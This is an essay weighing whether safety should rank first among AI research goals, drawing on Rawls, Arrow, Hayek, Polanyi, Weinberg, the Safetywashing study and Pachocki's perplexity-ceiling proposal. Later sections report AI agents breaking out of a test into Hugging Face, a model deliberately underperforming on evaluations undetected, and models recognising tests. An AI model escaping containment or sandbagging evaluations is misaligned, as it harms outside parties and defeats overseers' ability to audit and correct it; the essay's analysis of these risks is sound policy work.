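Everyone in the argument so far wants some goal to rank first, even if it is used only to choose among the projects that a limit allows. Value pluralists doubt that any goal can, because they think the things people want from AI, such as health, knowledge, freedom and survival, differ too much in kind for one of them to measure the rest. Other critics don't object to measuring goods, but they don't want anybody to rank them for everybody else.

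People often treat these objections as one, though either can be true without the other. A pluralist may think no calculation can decide between safety and medicine, and so want a public board to choose. An economist who thinks everything can be priced may still not trust a board to set the prices.

### Why people want a dominant end

In section 83 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls says it seems mad to subordinate all one's aims to a single end. He thinks people are drawn to such an end because they want a procedure for making every decision. With a dominant end, every choice becomes a question about means, which an expert can answer. Rawls doubts that such a procedure exists.

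Rawls's example of a person with a single aim is Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, who wanted above all to serve God and tried to care about health and wealth only where they helped him do so. Few people find this aim fanatical, and Rawls thinks that is because it is vague. God's purposes may include most of what people already care about. If the aim were something definite, such as power or money, the fanaticism would be obvious.

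The same is true of safety. Putting safety first sounds reasonable when "safety" is meant broadly, but a developer that means only the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and gives up a cure for a disease to raise that chance by one part in a million, sounds like Rawls's fanatic.

In section 84 Rawls considers avoiding this by converting every good into pleasure and maximising that. He argues that the conversion fails because pleasures also differ in kind, and a short intense one may compete with a long mild one, so we would still have to choose between pleasures. K, the value of the future in the earlier examples, has the same weakness. It combines health, knowledge and freedom into one number with no stated method for adding them up.

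Supporters of ranking safety first can reply that Rawls was describing a person's whole life, while an organization can specialize. A fire brigade can reasonably put fires first because other organizations meet needs such as schooling. But a developer's commercial and scientific aims create the danger that its safety goal addresses, whereas a fire brigade's other work doesn't start fires.

Rawls himself gave equal liberty priority over income. This was consistent with his argument because a principle of justice limits how people pursue their aims and isn't one of those aims. His argument therefore counts against making safety a developer's only purpose, but not against setting a limit on risk.

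Isaiah Berlin, the Oxford historian of ideas, had a more political worry. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) he argued that genuine goods conflict, so a society that gives up some liberty for more equality loses something the equality doesn't replace. Thirty years later, in *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, he warned that people who believe in a perfect final society will accept any sacrifice to reach it. Bostrom's figures for the number of future lives could lead someone to reason the same way.

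But preventing extinction is a much more modest aim than perfecting society, and it leaves later generations free to keep disagreeing. In the same lecture, Berlin called the avoidance of extreme suffering the first public obligation but insisted that no priority is final. He was probably closer to the people who want a limit than to those who want no ranking at all.

### A test for goods without a common scale

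The legal philosopher Joseph Raz defined two options as incommensurable in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The usual test for incommensurability relies on a small improvement, and the philosopher Ruth Chang has done the most to develop it.

Suppose an interpretability programme, A, would let engineers detect one common form of deception in AI models, and a medical AI programme, B, would save 50,000 patients a year. A manager who has thought hard about both can't say that either is better. Now suppose a slightly improved version of B, called B+, would save 50,500.

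- Neither A nor B is better than the other.
- B+ is better than B.
- B+ is not better than A, because 500 more patients don't settle a comparison of this kind.
- So A and B are not equally good. If they were, anything better than B would also be better than A.

Raz concludes that A and B cannot be compared. Chang thinks they can, and that one option can be "on a par" with another, rather than better, worse or equal. Her argument starts with a poor example of one kind of good. A is clearly better than a medical project that relieves ten people's mild headaches, so the two kinds of project are comparable. Somebody could improve the headache project in small steps until it was as good as B, and it seems unlikely that any one step would make comparison with A impossible. Critics reply that this looks like the puzzle about how many grains make a heap, where reasoning by small steps also leads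 to false conclusions.

A more basic problem is that ignorance produces the same pattern. If two large jars of beans look about equally full, I can't say which holds more, and adding one bean to either won't change that, even though one may well hold more. Chang replies that in some cases there is nothing left to find out, as when a person tastes coffee and tea and prefers neither. Research managers are never in that position, because they don't know how many patients B will save or whether A's detector will work. The test therefore describes a manager's difficulty well but gives only weak evidence that there is no common scale for the value of AI programmes.

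Treating programmes as on a par also has a drawback. A manager who has funded B+ may switch to A, since B+ isn't better than A, and later switch to B, since A isn't better than B. Both choices are permissible, but together they leave her helping 500 fewer patients a year, with nothing gained in return. To avoid this, she has to remember what she gave up or commit to a plan.

Supporters of safety can accept Chang's argument. If options of different kinds are comparable when the gap between them is large, we can judge a serious chance of killing everyone to be worse than losing a slightly better headache pill without a common scale. Pluralism makes the comparison hard when the gap is smaller. A developer could set its limit where the comparison is still easy, but it would then allow some risks that many people consider questionable.

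### Criteria as voters

The strongest reply to the pluralist comes from voting theory. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can turn several people's rankings into one group ranking while meeting four modest conditions. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, applied the theorem to how scientists choose between theories, treating accuracy, simplicity and scope as voters who each rank the theories.

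A developer's goals can be voters too. Suppose three goals rank the three programmes from the earlier examples as follows.

| Goal | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | A, interpretability | B, medical AI | C, larger model |
| Health | B, medical AI | C, larger model | A, interpretability |
| Revenue | C, larger model | A, interpretability | B, medical AI |

Majority voting among the three goals can't rank these programmes. A ranks above B on safety and revenue, B ranks above C on safety and health, and C ranks above A on health and revenue. Whichever programme the managers fund, another ranks higher on two of the three goals.

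Arrow's conditions apply to any rule that produces a complete and consistent ranking, with ties allowed:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works however the goals rank the programmes.
- *Unanimity*, which Arrow called the weak Pareto condition: if every goal puts one programme above another, so does the rule.
- *Independence*: the rule's ranking of two programmes depends only on how each goal ranks those two.
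- *No dictator*: there is no goal that gets its way whenever it prefers one programme to another.

Independence is the least obvious condition. Suppose a developer gives each programme two points for a first place and one for a second. The ranking is A, B, C for safety and B, A, C for health, so A and B tie on three points. Then the medical team discovers that C, a larger model, would help patients more than A, interpretability work, and the health ranking becomes B, C, A. Now B beats A by three points to two. The discovery about C broke the tie, even though the order of A and B is unchanged in both rankings.

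With three or more options, no rule meets all four conditions. The proof is short if there are only two goals. Suppose programme A ranks above programme B on safety, B ranks above A on health, and the rule puts A at least level with B. By independence, the rule must do so whenever the two goals disagree in this way. Now suppose the safety ranking is A, B, C and the health ranking is B, C, A. Both rankings put B above C, so by unanimity the rule does too. Since the rule puts A at least level with B, it must put A above C, although A ranks above C only on safety. By independence again, the rule must follow the safety ranking whenever the goals disagree in this way about A and C. Similar steps show that it must follow the safety ranking on every other pair, including A and B, so it could not have tied those two, and safety is the dictator. If the rule had put B above A instead, the same argument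 would make health the dictator.

Arrow's theorem is awkward for a pluralist who says that each goal can rank programmes but that nobody can compare how strongly different goals favour them. If she also wants a complete ranking and accepts Arrow's other conditions, one goal must decide the order of any two programmes that it does not rank equally. The other goals can at most break ties, so that one goal has lexical priority. A supporter of safety can then argue that, since one goal must have priority, it should be safety, because safety protects all the others.

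However, the theorem doesn't determine which goal should override the others. Revenue would satisfy it as well as safety would. Choosing safety requires a separate argument, for instance one based on the difference between delaying a cure and losing it forever.

Okasha also gives a reason to distrust dictators. Real data contain random errors, and a theory that fits the data perfectly usually fits the errors too. Fit with the data therefore shouldn't settle every choice between theories, as a strict empiricist might let it. Estimates of catastrophic risk contain far more error than most scientific data, so a developer that always picks the programme with the highest estimated safety will often be misled by errors in the estimates.

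The pluralist can also refuse to give a complete ranking. She could rank one programme above another only when it ranks higher on every goal, which meets all four conditions. But no programme in the table above ranks higher than another on every goal, so this rule does not help the managers rank them.

Another way to avoid the problem is to question the first condition. Michael Morreau and Jacob Stegenga criticised the comparison between theories and elections, and Okasha has replied to both. One objection is that criteria may be able to rank a given set of options in only a few ways, so the rule needn't handle every conceivable ranking. That would help a manager with three known projects more than a developer writing a frontier safety framework before it knows what its next models will be like. *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (Boyer-Kassem, 2026) still describes a debate over whether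 the comparison works.

### Comparing strengths

The economist Amartya Sen found the most useful way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result. He noticed that Arrow's rule uses very little information. It takes into account that A is safer than B, but not how much safer. Okasha explains that adding the size of these differences isn't enough by itself, because the rule also needs a way to compare a gain on one goal with a gain on another.

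A ranking may need only percentage comparisons between goals. If each goal has a true zero and no negative values, a manager can compare a five per cent loss of safety with a ten per cent gain in health without finding a common unit for them. The product P × K uses this kind of comparison. It obeys unanimity and independence, and neither P nor K is a dictator. Okasha's own example has the same form. Bayesians, who treat scientific inference as a matter of probability, rank theories by multiplying how plausible each theory was before the evidence by how well it predicts that evidence.

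But once strengths are comparable, too many rules are acceptable. For example, a developer could multiply K by the tenth power of P, which makes a small percentage change in safety count about ten times as much as the same percentage change in K.

| Option | P × K | P¹⁰ × K |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90 | 34.9 |
| A, interpretability | 90.5 | 36.9 |
| B, medical AI | 91.8 | 35.6 |
| C, larger model | 97.9 | 34.3 |

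Both rules satisfy the same conditions, but the larger model ranks first under one and last under the other. Similarly, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn thought that two scientists could agree on what makes a theory good, weight accuracy and simplicity differently, and choose different theories without either being irrational.

People who maximise expected value have a reason to prefer the first column, since P is a probability and they multiply values by probabilities. That rule settles how to combine P with K, but they still have to decide how much health, knowledge and freedom should each count within K, which was the pluralist's original objection.

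*Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes a less numerical method, in which people use the same set of verdicts for every criterion. A developer might call each programme good, fair or poor on safety, health and revenue. This is easier than estimating P and K, but somebody must still decide how bad "poor" on safety is compared with "poor" on revenue, which means weighing the criteria in words instead of numbers.

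A pluralist who wants a complete ranking must either let one good override all the others or weigh the goods against each other. Neither result gives safety a special place, but both show that valuing several goods doesn't excuse the pluralist from saying how much of one they would trade for another.

### Hayek on shared ends

The economist Friedrich Hayek was more interested in who would get to apply a common scale of goods than in whether one exists. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he argued that a government can't direct a whole economy by one plan unless it has a complete ranking of everybody's needs. No such ranking exists, because people agree about only a few things. He compared citizens who vote for a plan without agreeing on its aims to people who set out on a journey together before deciding where to go, with the result that most of them may end up somewhere they didn't want to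 be.

Hayek thought people could live in peace without shared goals if they shared rules. Property and contract law let a doctor and a brewer trade without agreeing on whether health matters more than beer. He therefore held that no single goal should take absolute priority in peacetime, not even ending unemployment, which nearly everyone wanted in 1944.

If Hayek was right, a government shouldn't direct all AI research towards safety, however popular safety is. But he had no objection to banning poisonous substances or requiring precautions in their use, as long as the rules applied to everyone. He also admitted that the market alone can't deal with factory smoke, because it harms people who never agreed to it. A catastrophe caused by AI would be the extreme case of such harm, so Hayek's principles allow a government to set a limit on risk.

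Hayek also allowed one exception to his rule against single purposes, for wars and other temporary disasters. Some supporters of strict priority would say that the arrival of advanced AI is such an emergency. But on Thorstad's models the danger might last for centuries, and an emergency power to direct research would then last as long. Hayek would have feared that power almost as much as the danger, so anyone who relies on his exception needs to say when it would end.

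### Polanyi's jigsaw

Hayek wrote mostly about the economy, but Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, made a related case about research. In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) asks how many helpers could quickly finish an enormous jigsaw puzzle together. Giving each helper a separate pile of pieces fails, because few pieces in any pile fit together. Putting one person in charge is no better, because everyone else waits for instructions. The best method is to let all the helpers work on the same puzzle in sight of one another, so that whenever somebody fits a piece, the others can look for the new places it opens up.

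Polanyi thinks scientists work this way by reading one another's published results and choosing problems that suit their own abilities. They judge a result by its plausibility, originality and scientific value. Scientific value depends on accuracy, importance to the wider system of knowledge, and the interest of the subject. Each scientist can judge only a small part of science, including the fields next to their own. These overlapping judgments link fields as distant as astronomy and medicine and produce roughly common standards, which can guide appointments and grants.

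Unlike some pluralists, Polanyi thinks that goods can be compared, but he wants thousands of people to do it piecemeal. He says that physics makes up for its dull subject matter with its accuracy, while biology's more interesting subject matter makes up for its lack of accuracy. In a footnote, he suggests that people could use the same overlapping judgments to divide public money among purposes that have no price.

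Polanyi's main evidence against central direction is an episode he took part in. In 1945 a British committee that funded universities asked the Royal Society, the country's academy of sciences, to list neglected subjects that deserved more support. The Society's specialists drew up lists, and Polanyi found the one for chemistry vague and trivial. The recommendations the Society sent to the universities a year later had almost no effect. Polanyi's own department never heard of the chemists' main proposal, a strong school of analytical chemistry.

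One weak committee doesn't show that central direction always fails. Polanyi also excludes from his argument the large amount of work done in industrial and government laboratories, and AI developers are industrial laboratories. Managers at these companies already decide who gets computing power, so leaving it to mutual adjustment isn't really an option. His argument applies better to the field as a whole, where academics and competing companies build on one another's work.

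### When one mistake can harm everyone

The jigsaw method depends on mistakes being easy to undo. If a helper forces a piece into the wrong place, the others notice and take it out, and the puzzle is undamaged. But if one wrong piece could set fire to the table, the result would depend on the least careful helper, and nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.

AI mistakes already reach beyond the people who make them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they damaged a company that had no part in the test. LawAI's account of a discussion of these incidents lists Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute alongside OpenAI as organisations that announced serious containment failures within a few weeks. Polanyi could describe these announcements as mutual adjustment, since each developer can learn from the others' failures. But developers can learn only from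 failures that someone survives, so mutual adjustment can't be the only protection against a catastrophe that would kill everyone.

In Polanyi's account, scientists adjust to standards of plausibility, originality and importance, none of which measures danger. A finding that meets them scores well whether it leads to a vaccine or a weapon.

Polanyi's best-known example comes from January 1945, when a BBC panel asked him and Bertrand Russell what technical uses the theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of one, but within months there was the atomic bomb. Polanyi concludes that nobody can steer science towards practical benefits, because nobody can foresee them. But the example also suggests that scientists who follow their own curiosity can't foresee the harms, and a safety board in 1905 would have readily approved Einstein's paper.

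Supporters of safety can answer that a board should act later, when people start to build something dangerous. By 1945 the physicists designing the bomb knew what it was for. Polanyi says that people can stop a branch of science, or cripple it, but can't shape it. If so, that is a reason not to rank basic research by its expected contribution to safety, but it doesn't rule out halting a particular training run.

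### Whose safety?

In AI, the dispute about who sets the ranking has become partly a dispute about what "safety" means. *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), an editorial in *Science* by Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, called the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety inadequate. They wanted a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies AI systems together with the people and institutions that use them. They argue that when nobody restrains digital technology, people use it to gain money and influence, which harms democracy, human rights and social justice (quoted in Albergotti, 2024, *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*). In their view, protecting these things is part of making AI safe.

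Whoever defines safety also decides which goals come first. If a few companies and researchers define it as preventing extinction, a worker unfairly fired by an algorithm has no claim under the top goal, and she had no say in the definition.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, tried to find out what safety researchers study. They searched two indexes of academic papers for work on AI that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", up to 1 November 2023. They found 2,666 papers, then added 117 more by working outwards from 11 influential papers. Removing papers that weren't mainly about AI, didn't give safety as a motive, or applied only to one narrow field left 383.

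The largest of the eight groups of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as image classifiers that fail on slightly corrupted pictures. The smallest covered undesirable behaviour, including AI agents that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction, and contained the few papers that directly discussed existential risk. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) reports that roughly two thirds of the papers proposed or tested practical remedies.

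Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that the field needs a pluralistic idea of safety. They worry that equating safety with survival drives away researchers who care about other harms and makes people who doubt the extinction scenarios resist safety measures in general. Kasirzadeh adds that societies may never agree on the chance of extinction but can still agree that self-driving cars should obey speed limits.

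The review shows that much safety research has nothing to do with extinction. But it probably understates the share that concerns it, because it mostly leaves out preprints, company research and online forums, where many people who worry about extinction publish. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these gaps. The review also covers only work from before the containment failures of 2026, which made some of the smallest group's theoretical worries practical.

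Even with a perfect count, a developer wouldn't know what to put first. Doctors publish a great deal about common conditions, but that doesn't make them more urgent than a rare plague. Kasirzadeh's speed limits are easy to agree on, but the developer still has to decide whether its next hundred engineers should work on those or on loss of control.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about extinction from AI, argues in Albergotti's article that stopping AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI systems lend fairly should have different names because they are different problems. Nelson replies that researchers always used "safety" broadly and that the narrow meaning is newer.

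Her history doesn't settle how to rank the problems. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) counts all efforts to prevent or reduce harm from AI as safety work and argues that people should judge each on its merits. That is a reasonable way to define a field of study, but a developer who adopted it as a top goal would still have to weigh fair loans against protection from bioweapons.

### Resilience instead of a top goal

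Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, come closest to Polanyi's view. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that society should handle AI much as it handled electricity and the internet. Their main policy is to build resilience, the ability to withstand and adapt to harm from any source.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect developers to prevent most misuse, because a model often has no information about what its work is for. A criminal who sends fraudulent emails may ask an AI model to find public information about an employee and then to write a persuasive message. Both tasks are innocent by themselves, and only the criminal's own software combines them. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences in email filters, browsers and staff training. They would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous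 materials to defend against biological weapons.

They also reject compromise with the view that superintelligence might escape control. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands could help contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate power, which they regard as the greater danger. Making models widely available would spread power but might release a dangerous system. A government can't reduce both risks with the same policy, and they don't expect evidence to settle the disagreement soon.

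Narayanan and Kapoor's sequel, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), makes the link with Polanyi clearer. Resilience needs many decision-makers, including hospitals, power companies, schools and several government agencies. Restricting access to models relies on a single barrier, and they estimate that openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones. They admit that governments have been bad at the slow, ordinary work that resilience requires.

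The history of computer security supports the case against a single ranking. Worms and viruses once spread across the internet almost unopposed. Defenders responded with better browsers, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, without restricting access to computers. Tools that find software flaws far faster than any human have been free for years, and defenders came to rely on them.

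The same history includes a period when 15-year-olds could take down major websites. Society recovered because the attacks were survivable. Supporters of safety will reply that people can't adapt to a pandemic or a loss of control that kills them first. For a catastrophe of that size, preparation has to come before the capability.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic loss of control a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They expect organisations to give AI systems important decisions only after the systems have behaved well in less important ones. On this view, a robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to hurry would never be given important decisions. The Hugging Face break-in partly supports their view, because OpenAI stopped work and tightened its controls. But the agents did their damage during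 a test, before anyone had trusted them with an important decision, so the safeguard Narayanan and Kapoor expected did not prevent it.

Much also depends on how capable AI can become. *AI as Normal Technology* gives an account of how humans keep control, but the reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* points out that this account isn't meant to cover superintelligence. The original paper treats that idea, as usually described, as incoherent. Someone who thinks superintelligence is possible has little reason to accept that part of the argument.

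The disagreement over policy is narrower than the one over superintelligence. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access to advanced models might help for a short time, and that a head start could give defenders the advantage. A developer with a safety limit can provide that head start by holding back a dangerous model while hospitals and power companies repair their systems. If the delay lasts only a few months, as Kapoor and Narayanan expect, it is useful only if somebody spends that time preparing.

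## Can research be ranked by its effect on safety?

A head start of a few months helps only if people use it for research that makes the world safer. So even a developer that is certain safety comes first needs a way to tell which research does that. Governments had a similar problem in the 1960s, when they were funding far more science than before but could no longer afford everything scientists wanted.

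### Weinberg's criteria

In a 1963 article, Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, proposed a way to choose between scientific fields. He presented it again to physicists in *Criteria for scientific choice* (Weinberg, 1964), where he said he wanted a scale of values for comparing fields as different as high-energy physics and oceanography.

He began with two internal criteria, which scientists in the field can judge: whether the field is ready for rapid progress, and whether the people in it are any good. He then added three external ones. A field has technological merit if it supports a technology that society wants, scientific merit if it helps neighbouring sciences, and social merit if it serves human welfare and values.

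Weinberg gave the external criteria more weight. A field can meet the internal criteria with excellent work that nobody outside it needs, and its own members are badly placed to notice this. Polanyi had trusted scientists to judge work in neighbouring fields. Weinberg's criterion of scientific merit also depends on neighbouring fields, but his other two external criteria depend on what the rest of society wants.

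He then graded five fields. Molecular biology got an A+ for scientific merit. High-energy physics had the best people and plenty to discover, but he thought it had almost no bearing on technology or human welfare and took too many brilliant researchers away from other work. He would have graded it higher if East and West had built a giant accelerator together, since that would have had social merit.

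The physicist Victor Weisskopf accepted all three external criteria but rejected how Weinberg applied them, and the two men did not arrive at the same grades. In Weisskopf and Weinberg's *Two open letters* (1964), Weisskopf wrote that he could not follow the argument about high-energy physics. Both men had a stake in the matter, since Weisskopf ran CERN, the European laboratory for high-energy physics, and Weinberg, who had given nuclear energy high marks, ran a nuclear laboratory.

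Here is how two AI programmes might do on Weinberg's criteria.

| Criterion | Interpretability | A much larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for rapid progress | Partly | Yes |
| Good people | Yes | Yes |
| Technological merit | High, if the goal is to catch dangerous models | High for almost any use of AI |
| Scientific merit | Fairly low outside AI | Very high, since it could help most sciences |
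| Social merit | High, if it helps to prevent a catastrophe | Wealth and medicine, but also danger |

The larger model probably ranks first, because its danger counts in only one row and Weinberg's scale had no good way to record harm. His harshest judgment of high-energy physics was that it had no value to technology or welfare, but AI research can do more harm than good. Weinberg asked how much good a field does, so a safety goal changes his question to whether the field does good or harm, and then how much.

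In a sequel, Weinberg made another suggestion, which is easier to apply. He thought applied research should compete with other ways of reaching the same goal, not with unrelated research. To slow population growth, for example, a government could pay for research into better contraceptives or hand out existing ones. A developer that wants to reduce risk should likewise compare interpretability research with better protection against theft, or with waiting six months, before comparing it with medical AI.

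### Training from human feedback

It is often hard to say whether research makes catastrophe more or less likely. Training from human feedback is the best-known example. A developer shows people two answers from a model and asks which they prefer. The developer then trains a second model to predict those choices and uses its predictions to reward the original model for answers people would like.

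Training a model on human preferences can make it safer. People usually prefer answers that follow their instructions, and a developer can ask them to give dangerous answers lower ratings. But people also prefer clever answers to stupid ones, so the same training favours capability. It also makes models easier to sell, which brings in money to build larger ones. And since the reward depends on what people like, a model may learn to tell them what they want to hear.

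*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) collects arguments for and against treating alignment as separate from capability. Supporters of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems follow the goals of the people running them, distinguish what a system can do from whether anyone can direct it. For example, a system might keep all its skills in a new situation but lose the goal its developers gave it. Critics reply that the preferences developers train on concern tasks such as summarising documents and completing code, so "alignment" mostly means building a better product.

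Ren and colleagues call both sets of arguments dubious because equally plausible reasoning leads to opposite conclusions. That is a little harsh on the point about new situations, which describes a real way a capable system can go wrong but doesn't show that training from human feedback prevents it.

Differential technology development ranks research by whether it speeds up safeguards more than dangers, which at least makes clear what to estimate. In the earlier example, a dangerous capability arrived three years before its safeguard, at a risk of two per cent a year. If research on human feedback brings the safeguard forward by six months and the danger forward by four, the total risk falls from 5.9 to 5.6 per cent. If it actually brings the danger forward by seven months, the risk rises to 6.0 per cent. An error of three months in a forecast that covers a decade can therefore change whether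 the research is judged to reduce or increase the risk.

Interpretability research could also reduce safety, because engineers who understand a model better may see how to make it more capable. It is easier to judge whether a project helps or harms safety when the project has one main effect. It is hardest for work that changes how every later model is built, which also has the largest effects.

### Checking safety scores against capability

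In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues measured whether models that do well on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) are simply the more capable models. If so, a developer could train a bigger model and advertise its higher safety scores as safety research, which they call safetywashing.

For language models, the method has three steps.

1. Collect many models' scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense, and put every test on the same scale.
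2. Find the single weighted combination of the tests that best captures how the models differ. This is the first principal component in statistics, and a model's value on it is its capabilities score. For the 26 chat models in the main analysis it accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation.
3. Rank the models by capabilities score and again by a safety benchmark, and compute how closely the two orders agree (Spearman's correlation). Identical orders give 100 per cent and unrelated orders about zero.

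If two lists rank five models in the same order, except that the first and second are swapped and so are the fourth and fifth, the correlation between the lists is 80 per cent.

The results for two common tests of whether models give answers people prefer were not far from that.

| Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with computing power used in training |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
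| LMSYS Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |

For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, are meant to measure much the same thing and correlate at 81.5 per cent. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average, so MT-Bench correlated more closely with general capability than two capability tests typically did with each other. Some of the best base models, which had no chat training, scored higher on MT-Bench than many chat models.

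Ren and colleagues conclude that AI safety research should be defined as work on goals that are measurably separate from general capability, and that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark should report how strongly its scores correlate with general capability. They found it hard to predict which benchmarks would prove separate from capability.

A high correlation between benchmark scores and capability suggests that developers will probably improve the scores anyway as they build larger models, so a safety budget would do more good elsewhere. The benchmark may still measure something real, since a more capable model may cause fewer accidents. A low correlation isn't a sign of quality either, because a benchmark that awarded points at random would have a correlation near zero.

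The definition also leaves out some things that matter for safety. If a method makes models much safer and slightly more capable, a developer should want to know about it, even if its benchmark fails the test. The test is therefore better for catching false claims of progress than for ranking true ones.

All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may no longer hold. By 2026 OpenAI had also found that Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without getting caught, which is another reason to distrust the scores. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects models to become more aware of when someone is testing them and today's methods of auditing alignment to get worse, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. If a model can recognise a safety test, its score may depend more on that ability than on its safety.

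### Asking the experts

If nobody can measure the effect of research on safety, experts could still vote on it. Physicists have tried voting on research more thoroughly than most. In 1969 the nuclear physicist Allan Bromley took charge of a national survey of physics, run by a committee of 17 that included Weinberg. About 200 physicists took part, and the 1972 report set priorities among about 69 parts of the subject.

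Bromley (2003), in *What Criteria Should Be Used to Establish Funding Priorities?*, recalls that the committee never claimed its priorities represented a consensus among physicists, and that ranking made enemies. But politicians and officials welcomed the list. He understood why when he later became science adviser to President George H. W. Bush. Reports without rankings made every project sound worth funding, because enthusiasts for the projects had written them.

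Astronomers did better, partly because there were fewer of them and they could agree. Over 40 years, the US government followed their priorities fairly closely. That success made them reluctant to change the middle of the queue, even after discoveries such as the accelerating expansion of the universe. A fixed queue would cause more trouble in AI research, which moves much faster than telescope building.

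The Singapore Consensus of 2025, written by AI safety researchers from several countries, sorts safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems in use. These categories help people divide up the work, but they don't determine which area should have priority when there isn't enough computing power for all three.

Experts may also overlook the areas that matter most. Ziosi and colleagues looked for unsolved problems at each stage of AI risk management, and they warn against treating a stage with few listed problems as more advanced or less important. People may understand it too poorly to say what is wrong. A vote among experts would probably favour problems that are already well described. Ziosi and colleagues also blame the speed of technical change for a lack of stable scientific consensus.

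Bromley preferred to agree on the criteria first, because they last longer than the priorities. He suggested scoring each project from 1 to 10 on six questions, such as whether it might affect other sciences or contribute to national security, and adding up the scores. If a developer made safety one of the six, even the most dangerous project would get a point for it, because the scale starts at 1. If that project scored 10 on everything else, its total would be 51, and it would beat a project that scored 8 on everything, which would get 48. Counting safety double would reverse the order, with 52 against 56. Bromley allows such weights if people agree on them in advance, but the ranking then depends heavily on the weights they choose.

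### Pachocki's proposal

Since safety is hard to measure, a developer might measure capability instead and stop when it gets too high. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Pachocki proposed that the whole industry do this, using a number researchers already track during training.

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it has not seen before. If the text has N tokens and the model gave the correct ones the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, then

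log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)/N.

Suppose a model gives the three correct tokens in a short text probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, its log-perplexity is 1.03 and its perplexity is e^1.03, or about 2.8. Lower values are better for both. A perplexity of 2.8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing at random among 2.8 tokens.

Pachocki thinks this number matters because most of what a modern model can do comes from pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict a huge amount of text. Later stages mostly bring out abilities learned in pretraining. Predicting text is also equivalent to compressing it, since a program that can guess what comes next needs to store less.

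OpenAI published its own scores, measured on internal code that the models had not trained on. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports the values in the second column below. The third and fourth columns follow from them if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual. The fourth is the typical (geometric average) probability that the model assigned to the correct token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability | What the models could newly do |
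|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | Reason usefully in written steps |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | Below about 2.2 | Above about 45% | Transformative work in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A later upgrade | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Solve open mathematical problems |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 2.0 | About 50% | Unknown |

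Pachocki connects these seemingly small differences with large changes in what models can do. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year. Once it switched to a model at about 0.76, the model began answering long-standing questions one after another. He thinks AI research could change as suddenly, perhaps in 2027, if AI systems start finding better ways of pretraining. AI will help with safety research too, but he doubts it will help enough for that research to keep up.

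He therefore wants developers to agree on a ceiling, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay under it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a sufficient advance is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers would then agree on a higher ceiling and a new condition for passing it. He also wants common standards for testing the most capable models before anyone uses them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he gave neither a value for the ceiling nor a date.

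Pachocki lists four weaknesses himself, which Mint's *Explained* quotes at length.

Scores from different developers are hard to compare because developers test on different text, train on different mixtures of data, and divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 12-character line of code equally well, each with a total of 3.0 on the logarithmic scale. If one divides the line into three tokens and the other into four, their log-perplexities are 1.0 and 0.75. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead gives 0.25 for both. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests dividing by bytes in future comparisons. For now, Microsoft has used OpenAI's test text and division into tokens, and reports a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model.

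Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. Pachocki admits that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A developer whose model scores 0.75 knows that new abilities may appear by 0.70, but not whether they will be in proving theorems or designing weapons.

The third weakness, and the most serious for a ceiling, is that written reasoning makes models far more capable without reducing perplexity at all. Mowshowitz notices in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though almost three years separate them. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from work done after pretraining. If developers had agreed in 2023 on a ceiling just past GPT-4, they could have made most of that progress without reaching it. Pachocki says that other measurements should count too, but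 he hasn't said which ones.

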